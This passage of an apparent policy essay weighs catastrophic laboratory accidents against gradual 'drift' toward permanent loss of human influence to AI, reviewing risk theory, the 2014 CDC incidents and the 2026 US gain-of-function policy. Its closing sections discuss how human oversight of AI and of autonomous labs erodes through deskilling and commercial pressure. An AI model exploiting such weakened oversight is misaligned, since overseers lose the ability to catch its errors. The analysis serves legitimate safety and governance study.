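Here E[*M*] is the amount of consumption people should be willing to give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future, and *λ* measures how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. Studies of how people value their own lives suggest a *λ* of about 100. Under the welfare formula above, this amounts to capping the harm at a 99% loss of consumption, while a *λ* of 1,000 raises the cap to 99.9%. Weitzman thought the right figure for civilisation was presumably much higher than 100 but did not claim to know it.

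Weitzman accepted that an analyst can always avoid an infinite answer by assuming a limit on the possible harm. But he objected that the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which the analyst has little basis for choosing. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its particulars (Weitzman, 2011).

An accident can kill at most 8 billion people, so expected deaths cannot be infinite. Weitzman's theorem matters only if an accident might destroy civilisation and the loss of civilisation is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. If biologists could show that no escaped pathogen would kill more than 100 million people, the theorem would not apply, because Weitzman exempted cases where we have solid prior knowledge that the damage is limited.

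William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, argued that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of planners deciding how far houses must be from an earthquake fault. If they consider only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century, they might choose 100 metres. As they consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the distance will usually settle at some value. Under the dismal theorem, it would keep growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, and there would be no best policy.

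He looked for this pattern in the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe declines were common, and output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the cases. But the frequency of declines dropped quickly enough with their size that the expected loss was finite at normal levels of risk aversion. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for all declines above 15%. For declines above 70% it was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so the result is less certain for the worst cases. The records of countries that survived also can't show how likely the whole world is to collapse.

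Nordhaus's objection to the way the theorem measures losses is harder to answer. If losing everything is infinitely bad, humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability that it will hit the Earth has a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat such a loss as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

He also points out that even a terrible outcome is irrelevant to a decision that cannot affect it. Suppose any accident that killed a billion people would come from a secret weapons programme. An inspection scheme for civilian laboratories that prevented half of the smaller accidents would save about 5,000 expected lives a year, whether or not the larger accidents were possible.

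### Ruin and irreversible loss

Some losses rule out the later gains that would otherwise offset them. A gambler with good odds will probably get rich over many bets, unless an early loss bankrupts him. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply this reasoning to whole societies, distinguishing harm that stays local from harm that can spread through an entire system and destroy it. If humanity ran a 0.1% risk of ruin every year, its chance of surviving would be about 37% over 1,000 years and 0.7% over 5,000. They conclude that ordinary comparisons of cost and benefit do not work for such risks, and that anyone who wants to do something that carries one should have to show that it is safe.

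An accident that killed 10 million people would not be ruin in this sense, because more than 99.8% of humanity would survive. The argument breaks the tie only if some accidents would be far worse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe. At that rate, the accident in the example has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing ruin each year, and humanity would have a 99.99% chance of avoiding ruin from it for 1,000 years. Someone who refused even that risk would also have to consider the risk of forgoing the research, since a natural pandemic might be worse if scientists had learned less.

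How much the principle forbids also depends on who decides that a danger is systemic. Taleb and colleagues thought nuclear accidents would stay local and left them to ordinary risk management, but wanted strict limits on genetically modified crops. Many scientists who work on such crops would reverse that ranking.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more modestly in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that if people expect to learn more about a danger, it is worth giving something up to keep their options open. For example, a government might delay an experiment for five years if a safer study could show in the meantime whether the virus would spread between people. It could still allow the experiment later, but it could not undo an escape. However, Sunstein recognises that precautions may also cause irreversible losses, a point Lipkin and Fischhoff made about closing laboratories.

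The government has some reason to deal with the risk of an accident first, because this keeps its options open. It can watch the steady loss and step in later, but an accident may kill millions before it can react. This reason holds only to the extent that the government would act on the annual figures for the steady loss.

### Whether deaths are worse when they happen together

A simple way to give large accidents extra weight is to measure the harm of an accident that kills *N* people as *N* raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 1, every death counts the same. If *a* is above 1, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts for more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. In the government's choice, the disaster is 1,000 times as deadly as a year of the steady loss and 1,000 times as rare, so

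weight of the disaster ÷ weight of the steady loss = 1,000^(*a* − 1)

With *a* at 1.2, the disaster counts about four times as much. This treats each year's 10,000 deaths as a single event. If each death were a separate event, the disaster would count about 25 times as much, although the number of deaths would be the same. Anyone using the formula therefore has to decide what counts as one accident, which is difficult for a slow social harm.

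Some safety rules imply an even larger weight. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants allows accidents that kill at least ten people at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 100 at most once in 10 million years. An accident ten times as deadly must therefore be 100 times as rare, which corresponds to an *a* of 2. By this standard, the disaster in the example is 1,000 times too frequent relative to the steady loss. The guideline was not written for pandemics, and it becomes absurd when extended to 10 million deaths, because it would allow one such accident in 100 million billion years, far longer than the age of the universe. It also applies to one plant at a time, so 30 laboratories could each meet such a limit while their combined risk was 30 times as high.

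In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defends giving rare disasters extra weight, using an example much like the government's choice. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and 200 certain deaths. The expected toll is 200 in each case, but he would address the risk of 200 million deaths first. Losing about two-thirds of the US population would, he argues, be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. The survivors might no longer have working hospitals, food supplies or courts.

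This is a good reason to count more than the immediate deaths, but the additional harms could go directly into the estimate. If the collapse of hospitals after the accident killed another three million people, the toll would be 13 million and the expected harm 13,000 deaths a year. Using an exponent instead combines such assumptions into a single number that nobody can check.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, went further and found insufficient justification for any formula based only on the number of deaths. One of their reasons is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic explained that a train crash may kill many people without disturbing society much, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetic engineering laboratory could have far larger effects if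 people took it as a sign of worse to come. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter and more expensive regulation of the whole industry. A pandemic traced to a laboratory would similarly change what people believed about every other laboratory, by an amount that would depend on what had gone wrong as well as on the number of deaths.

Surveys give little support to the idea that the public wants extra weight for large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed 19 sets of results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Three showed an aversion to catastrophe, 13 showed the opposite and three were mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents,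 while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. In another, Slovic and colleagues found that more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce accidents that kill one person than accidents that kill 300.

Rheinberger also estimated the exponent in a survey about road deaths and got 0.84. The table shows what this value and the others imply for the government's choice.

| Exponent *a* | Basis | Weight of the disaster compared with the steady loss |
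|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Rheinberger's road safety survey | One third |
| 1 | Every death counts equally | Equal |
| 1.2 | Mild aversion to large accidents | 4 times |
| 2 | Dutch guideline for hazardous plants | 1,000 times |

The road survey involved accidents with no more than a few deaths, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge 10 million deaths. Most of the other studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the choices were hypothetical. The answers also depend on the wording. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they described them as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result.

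People may have good reasons to prefer that deaths happen together. Rheinberger and Treich recall a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a family of four must fly and one of four aircraft has a defect. Each person's risk is the same whether they travel together or apart, but if they fly together, nobody is likely to be left to grieve. The US president and vice-president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. A pandemic on the scale of the example could kill whole families and also many people whose work others depend on, so neither case settles whether it is worse for deaths to happen together.

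Fairness matters as well. In another study, 53 people had to divide a limited supply of medicine among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, or leave 50 people with a 5% risk and the other 50 with a 15% risk. The expected number of deaths was ten either way. All but one chose equal shares, although this made an unusually high toll slightly more likely. They apparently cared more about treating people equally than about avoiding the worst total.

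Surveys cannot show that these preferences are right. People find it hard to feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and 10 million, so they may give large disasters too little weight. When a disaster is vivid, they can make the opposite mistake, concentrating on how bad it would be and barely considering how likely it is. Sunstein calls this "probability neglect". In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. Someone who treated the laboratory accident this way might give it nearly the same priority at 0.001% a year as at 0.1%, while someone who rounded 0.1% down to zero would ignore it.

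The main ethical objection to an exponent above 1 is that each death matters equally. A person who dies in a pandemic does not lose more because millions of others die too. With an exponent of 1.2, the government should accept a steady loss of up to about 31,600 deaths a year to remove a disaster with an expected toll of 10,000 a year. That could mean 21,600 more deaths a year, and the people at risk could reasonably object that their lives counted for less. A defender of extra weight needs to identify something else that is lost when many people die at once, such as a language, a profession or a functioning state.

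### Tiny chances of losing the whole future

Extinction is the clearest candidate for such an additional loss because it would prevent all future generations from living. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for making its prevention the top priority in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million expected lives. Bostrom proposed the rule of thumb that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

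Counting future people can overwhelm every other consideration. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption, the accident in the example has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, extinction adds 800 expected deaths a year, or 8%. If 10¹⁶ future people count too, it adds a billion a year, and the steady loss hardly matters by comparison. This result depends heavily on a probability that Millett and Snyder-Beattie described as somewhat arbitrary. It also depends on whether preventing people from existing is a harm comparable to killing them, which many philosophers deny.

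Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks some tiny chance of a sufficiently large benefit above a modest benefit that is certain. A person who reasoned this way might hand his wallet to any stranger who promised a large enough reward, because he could never be certain the stranger was lying. Most people find this ridiculous, but it is hard to construct a theory that avoids it.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a smaller benefit that is certain. Suppose that the government can save 10,000 people for certain. A 99% chance of saving 20,000 seems better. Cutting that chance by 1% of its current value while doubling the number of people again seems better still. After about 1,600 such trades, the government has a 1 in 10 million chance of an astronomically large benefit. If each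 trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better, this tiny chance must be better than saving 10,000 people for certain. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to refuse a trade somewhere, even though it looks as good as those before it. Wilkinson also argues that some ways of avoiding fanaticism make today's choices depend on how well people lived in ancient India, which the government can't change.

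Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would stop the trades by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which would exclude the 1 in 10 million chance of extinction from the government's calculation. Monton's threshold of around 1 in 2 quadrillion would still include it.

Whether a risk exceeds a threshold also depends on how we divide it. If 30 laboratories share the 0.1% chance equally, each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of causing the accident in a year. By Buffon's standard, every laboratory could ignore its own risk, although the government could not ignore the total. A sensible rule would have to apply to all the laboratories together and over a long period, but then most risks would exceed the threshold.

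*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) shows that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. It is reckless, giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one; it is timid, refusing an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk; or it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The strangeness of fanaticism therefore isn't enough to refute it, because every alternative is strange too, but the result doesn't show that fanaticism is correct.

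The government can take the accident seriously without settling this dispute. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to nearly 10% over a century, and people routinely insure against less likely events. Fanaticism becomes a problem only when the case for prevention relies on the risk of extinction.

### When the model may be wrong

Very small probabilities raise a practical problem as well. An estimate of one in a billion usually comes from a model, and the chance that the model contains a serious mistake is nearly always higher than one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

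chance of disaster = chance if the model is right × chance that it is right + chance if the model is wrong × chance that it is wrong

Fouchier estimated less than one onward infection in 33 billion years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. The overall risk is then about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so checking his reasoning would improve the estimate more than refining any of his numbers.

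The same correction hardly changes a larger estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the model behind the 0.1% figure is wrong and the true risk is zero, the overall estimate falls only to 0.09%. Allowing for mistakes therefore tends to raise very low estimates more than it lowers moderate ones. But someone must still estimate how high the risk would be if the model were wrong, and a pessimist could justify almost any total by choosing a large enough number. The correction is a reason to distrust extremely low estimates, but it doesn't provide accurate ones to replace them.

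Poor evidence has also limited the use of expected harm in AI policy. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to use common thresholds for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. For misuse, they base these thresholds on expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but judged the evidence on biological attacks too thin for a numerical threshold. Their method covers deliberate misuse, but the three numbers would be at least as hard to estimate for accidents.

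The nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other failures are (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). A laboratory regulator could do the same by banning certain experiments outside the highest containment, whatever the estimated chance of an escape. Such a rule would still help if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000. It would also stop some safe experiments, so the regulator would have to apply it only to the few experiments that could cause the greatest harm.

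### The same arguments applied to irreversible drift

The steady loss in the government's choice is a mild form of drift, because a later government could still end it. Suppose instead that drift had a 0.1% chance each year of leaving people permanently without influence. Most of the arguments for giving the accident extra weight would then apply to drift too.

Analysts are at least as likely to overlook ways drift could go badly, since it has no full precedent. The dismal theorem needs only harm without a known limit and too little data to rule out the worst, so the event need not be sudden. Weitzman quotes a definition of catastrophe as a harm "so great and sudden" that it seems to break with what came before, but his main example is climate change over about two centuries. He guessed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, and called these figures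 wildly uncertain. Anyone who uses the theorem to put accidents first would have to explain why the harm from gradually losing human influence could not be just as open-ended.

Taleb and colleagues describe ruin as harm that spreads through the whole system and prevents recovery, however quickly or slowly it happens. A permanent loss of control would meet both conditions, but most pandemics would not prevent recovery. Sunstein's argument for keeping options open may be even stronger for drift than for accidents. A government can preserve its ability to change course, at a modest yearly cost, by keeping enough trained staff to run its services without AI. A precaution against an accident must work before the first escaped pathogen spreads.

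Model error affects low estimates of drift in the same way it affects low estimates of accidents. If a forecaster puts the chance of irreversible drift at one in a million because voters would object, the figure is too low unless it allows for those objections failing.

Only the arguments that count deaths in a single event favour accidents specifically. An exponent above 1 and the Dutch guideline both depend on the number of people killed, and drift may kill nobody. But these arguments also have the weakest support, since survey results mostly go against them and Slovic and colleagues reject any measure based only on the number of deaths.

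Bostrom's argument covers both dangers, because either could be an existential catastrophe. Counting more future people makes both worse by the same factor, so it cannot change which matters more. If an accident has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing extinction, and irreversible drift has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would be as bad as extinction, drift is 1,000 times as important. If people would keep nine-tenths of what makes the future valuable even without influence, drift is only 100 times as important. If the probability of drift is really one in a billion, the accident matters more.

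## Whether one must choose between the two dangers

Accidents and gradual drift are partly connected, though ranking them treats them as separate dangers that compete for the same money. Slow changes in how people work can lead to accidents, and a pandemic could speed up slow changes in society. The next dollar also shouldn't automatically go to the larger danger, because the smaller one may be much easier to reduce.

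### How slow change leads to sudden accidents

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of a US space shuttle and its crew of seven in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had designed the shuttle's booster rockets assuming that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals. From 1981, they found burns on the seals after some flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that enough safety margin remained, and approved the next launch. In January 1986 the seals failed. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed. She found that the managers had mostly obeyed NASA's rules, so replacing a few reckless people would not have solved the problem.

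The term "practical drift", meaning the slow departure of everyday work from written rules, comes from Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000). In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots, the helicopter crews and the controllers in a radar plane had each adapted the rules to their own work. The helicopter crews, for instance, did not switch to the identification code that the fighter pilots expected inside the no-fly zone. These adaptations did no harm while the groups had little contact. When they met unexpectedly, each group assumed the others were following the written rules.

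Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why such departures tend to make work less safe. Managers want lower costs and staff want less effort, and both pressures push work towards the point where accidents happen. Nobody can see exactly where that point is. If a system has several layers of protection, weakening one usually has no visible effect.

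Suppose a laboratory has one dangerous fault a year and three independent checks, each of which misses a tenth of faults. A fault will get past all three about once in 1,000 years. If the staff grow careless and each check misses a fifth of faults, one will get through about once in 125 years, and if each misses half, about once in eight. When each check misses a fifth, the laboratory is eight times as dangerous as it was, yet it still has a 92% chance of going ten years without an accident. The staff could easily take those ten years as proof that the less careful checks were good enough.

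### The 2014 incidents at US federal laboratories

In June 2014 a scientist at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for colleagues who worked at a lower biosafety level. The scientist tried to kill the bacteria with a method nobody had shown to be reliable for anthrax. After 24 hours a test plate showed no growth, so the scientist sent the samples on. A week later a colleague noticed bacteria growing on the plate, which was still in the incubator only because the scientist had not yet managed to sterilise it. CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of staff. Nobody fell ill, and CDC later judged it unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live bacteria.

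CDC's investigation found that senior staff had not reviewed a written plan for the work and that a harmless strain would have worked. The same laboratory had also mistakenly sent out live anthrax in 2006. CDC had dealt with earlier incidents one at a time, and its director told Congress that it had missed the pattern. This resembles the normalisation of deviance, although the scientist in 2014, unlike the shuttle engineers, did not know anything was wrong. Snook's account fits the transfer better, because the staff who received the samples assumed someone had made them safe.

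Rasmussen's pressures are easier to see in a mistake at a CDC influenza laboratory that came to light the same summer. A scientist contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain, and CDC shipped it to another federal laboratory. The scientist had a heavy workload and a meeting to attend, and entry records showed that they spent 51 minutes in the laboratory on work that should have taken at least 90.

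In July 2014, Food and Drug Administration staff found six vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in a cold room on the NIH campus near Washington. Two contained live virus. An international agreement allowed only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to hold smallpox. Nobody had decided to break the agreement. The vials had stayed in a shared room for decades, and nobody had made a full inventory of it. This was practical drift in the sense that the room's contents no longer matched the written rule, but there is little sign of commercial pressure or of people accepting a known fault.

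These explanations are easy to apply after an accident, because investigators who look for departures from the rules will nearly always find some. They would probably also find some in laboratories that have had no accident. To show how much practical drift adds to the risk, researchers would have to inspect many laboratories and then track their accident rates. The 2014 incidents show that well-funded federal laboratories can drift, and the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments that October partly because of them.

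### Commercial pressure and reliance on AI in autonomous laboratories

The same could happen in autonomous laboratories, though this is an inference, since no investigation appears to have traced a biological accident to one. There would be pressure to review less, because a company that sells robotic experiments loses money whenever its machines wait for a person to approve a design, and a review has no visible benefit unless it finds something. In the GPT-5 run at Ginkgo, two of 480 plates had basic design flaws, so a human reviewer would have approved about 239 plates for every one worth stopping. After several months at that rate, reviewing only one plate in ten might seem sensible.

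People may also lose the skill to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so some other change may explain the drop. If the effect is real, people whom a laboratory keeps only to supervise its AI could get worse at supervising it each year.

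Gradual changes are easier to trace in software than in human habits, which change without leaving a record. An inspector can read the record of changes to a checking program and see when someone relaxed a limit, but only with access to the record and enough expertise to understand it.

### What a pandemic could do to institutions

A pandemic could in turn speed up gradual drift by weakening trust, concentrating power or making people more dependent on AI. Covid-19 offers some evidence on each.

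*The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support* (Bol and colleagues, 2021) found that Western Europeans surveyed just after a lockdown began trusted their government more than those surveyed just before. The gains did not extend to every institution or last everywhere. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then recovered slightly the following year. Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy used surveys from about 140 countries in *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (2020) and found that people who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in governments and elections later in life. The effect was larger where the government had been weak at the time, which suggests that a competent response limits the damage.

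An emergency can shift power, as happened in Hungary. In March 2020 its parliament let the government rule by decree without a time limit. Parliament ended that arrangement in June but made it easier to declare a new health emergency, and the government later used the war in Ukraine as grounds for emergency rule. Many other democracies gave up most of their special powers as the pandemic receded. Hungary's government was weakening checks on its power before 2020, so the pandemic may have sped up a change already under way.

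The evidence on reliance on AI is indirect, because Covid-19 arrived before AI could do much office work. The pandemic did show that emergency habits can last. Americans did about 7% of their paid working days at home in 2019, over 60% in the spring of 2020 and about 28% in 2023. In England, by contrast, people quickly rejected one automated system. When the government cancelled school examinations in 2020, the regulator used a statistical formula to help set the grades. The formula lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government went back to the teachers' grades within a week.

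The English case supports Jedlička's view that people resist. But teachers had already written down their own grades, so officials could go back to those. If a ministry replaced sick staff with AI during a future pandemic and never rehired them, it would have no such alternative. A pandemic traced to an accident at an autonomous laboratory could have the opposite effect, leading the public to demand less reliance on AI in general, much as the Three Mile Island accident turned many people against nuclear power.

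The link may still be too weak to change the ranking. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest figure for the chance of an accidental pandemic is 0.4% a year. If each pandemic had a 1% chance of causing irreversible drift, accidents would add 0.004 percentage points to the yearly chance of such drift. If that chance is otherwise 0.1%, accidents raise it by only a twenty-fifth. The 1% is invented, and the effect would be larger if a severe pandemic struck a society that had already handed over most of its work.

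### What extra effort buys

The benefit of an action depends on the size of the danger and on how much of it the action removes:

harm prevented = expected harm × share of the harm that the action removes

Someone who believes that drift is the greater danger could still favor spending the first $100 million on biosafety. Suppose drift has ten times the expected harm of laboratory accidents, and $100 million would remove 2% of the harm from accidents but only 0.1% of the harm from drift. Spending the money on accidents would then prevent twice as much harm. The next $100 million might do less for biosafety, because inspectors would already have fixed the worst laboratories. If it would remove only another 0.5% of the harm from accidents, the government should spend it on drift instead.

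### The US policy on high-risk research

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 is one of the most direct attempts to prevent a catastrophic accident. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calls it the first explicit government-wide ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy ends federal funding for such research but does not outlaw it.

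Earlier US policies relied partly on lists of agents. The new one covers any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants, food or the environment. The seven outcomes that can rule out funding are:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or better able to spread
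- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first item. It does not mention individual mirror molecules, which Adamala and colleagues also wanted to leave unrestricted.

The exemption for purely computational research ends once a proposal includes plans to build a dangerous design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government refers to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects. Instead, a group of officials from several agencies will monitor developments in AI and biology.

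The lead scientist on every project must first state in writing whether it might fall under the policy. If it might, the scientist and a review group of at least five experts at the institution write an analysis of the risks and benefits. The funding agency makes its own check and sends any potentially dangerous project it is considering to a single national review body, which should give its advice within 90 days. The agency then decides. The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said that the policy did not apply. These audits are a useful precaution because most scientists will give the same answer every year and may stop thinking about it.

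Scientists who unexpectedly produce a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and up to five years of future ones. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must also report similar work that others fund, but does not have to stop it. Institutions without federal money are only encouraged to adopt equivalent rules, so Chan's complaint about private research still largely applies.

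Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a quarter of research on potential pandemic pathogens takes place in the United States. If so, the policy could remove at most about a quarter of the worldwide risk from accidents in that research, apart from any US-funded work abroad. It would remove less if companies funded the work instead or scientists moved it to another country.

### Objections to the policy

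Scientists on both sides of the older dispute have criticised the wording. Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, said that the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The main difficulty is distinguishing a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, which rules out funding, from a potential for one, which leads to review. The definitions exclude outcomes that experts consider highly unlikely but give no figure for any of these levels. Two careful scientists could therefore classify the same experiment differently, and one of them would risk five years without grants.

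Some of the projects that officials have paused seem to have little to do with pandemics. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some research on antibodies. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the policy's broad definitions and heavy penalties will leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks.

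Wain-Hobson finds these complaints exaggerated. He points out that the seven categories closely follow those in the Fink report, which the National Research Council published in 2004, so scientists have had two decades to get used to them. He also asks why NIH, which pays for research on infectious diseases, would want to discourage it. He thinks the scientists who know an experiment best should have to consider its risks before they apply for funding, and he believes many failed to do so in the past.

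Wain-Hobson's point about the Fink report is weaker than it looks. That report listed experiments that deserved review before they went ahead, whereas the new policy bars funding for some of them, which is a new consequence even if the categories may be familiar. His argument about preparedness is better. In *Headwinds and harm*, he recalls an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship. Scientists could reassure the public because earlier research on the natural virus, which nobody had needed to enhance, had shown that it passes between people only with difficulty. But the example would not help a scientist whose tuberculosis project is among those on hold.

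Guidance from the agencies could settle much of this. The policy gives them 120 days to issue it in one clause (until 17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (until 16 January 2027). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's effective date. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to mid-November, said that the projects NIH had identified as potentially dangerous were still on hold until the agency set its own requirements.

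### The draft NIH biosafety policy

A less publicised proposal could affect many more laboratories. NIH's present biosafety guidelines cover research with genetically engineered material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing them with rules that also cover toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease. The rules would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project. Public comments closed on 19 October, and in November Harvard Medical School listed the draft as still under consideration. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

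Under the main changes in NIH (2026), institutions would have to tell NIH about every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, every confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection, and any release that could endanger the community. They would handle minor incidents themselves but would have to post all reports, major or minor, on a public website. At present, anyone who wants to read the reports NIH holds must request them.

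Public reports would give researchers a fuller count of accidents. They could also reveal practical drift, since a run of trivial incidents may show that staff have stopped following a rule. But staff might report less if their mistakes appeared online. American aviation deals with this by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons.

The draft would also loosen some rules. One member of an institution's biosafety committee could approve certain low-risk work without a full committee meeting. The committee could also lower the containment for moderately dangerous engineered agents without asking NIH, although NIH would still have to approve the first such request for more dangerous ones. These changes could improve safety if they gave committees more time for hazardous projects. If institutions instead used the time saved to cut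 staff, that would be an example of the pressure Rasmussen described.

### GovAI's proposals and the cost of prevention

Neither US policy was written mainly with AI in mind. GovAI proposes four measures that are:

1. AI companies would require proof of biosafety training or procedures before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities.
2. A central registry would collect accidents and near misses, including those that involve AI.
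3. Insurers, grant-makers and investors would consider a laboratory's safety standards before backing it.
4. Autonomous laboratories would have to meet containment standards, with conditions under which the machines must stop for review.

Requiring proof of biosafety would reach hobbyists and small companies that no inspector visits, but they could avoid the requirement by using a freely downloadable model of similar ability. Insurers and investors could influence the privately funded laboratories that the US funding ban does not cover. Stop conditions would deal with the speed of robotic work. If the robotic system in the earlier example had to stop for review after every 100 experiments, it would do an average of one flawed experiment between checks instead of 50. Stopping ten times a day would be expensive, so the rule would make sense only for hazardous work. No trial appears to have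 measured the effect of any of the four proposals on accidents.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of prevention. They assumed that spending $250 billion over a century on health systems and biosecurity would reduce the existential risk from biology by 1% of its size. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future years of life, equal to 10 billion people living for a million years, their model based on pathogen research puts the cost at roughly $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. Health services in rich countries often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of healthy life.

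Counting only deaths during the century makes the answer much less certain. The model implies 320 to 320,000 expected deaths a year from accidental pandemics. If a programme costing $2.5 billion a year prevented 1% of them, it would cost between about $780,000 and $780 million per life saved. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so the programme could be well worth the money or far too expensive. Better health systems would also save people from natural outbreaks, which this calculation leaves out. Both versions assume a 1% reduction, and if the true figure were 0.1%, every cost would be ten times as high.

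### Remedies for gradual drift

No comparable calculation exists for drift, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They suggest measuring human influence, limiting how much AI systems may decide or own, taxing the income those systems produce, and making democratic institutions faster and stronger. They also want research on how to keep whole economies and governments working in people's interests, since making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough.

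Human oversight is the remedy governments have tried most, and many already require a person to approve decisions that software recommends. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found little reason to think that people can provide the oversight required. Reviewers often accept bad advice and overrule good advice. Green also worried that human approval makes a faulty system look safe. His findings suggest that simply keeping a person in the process would do little to slow drift, though they do not rule out better forms of oversight.

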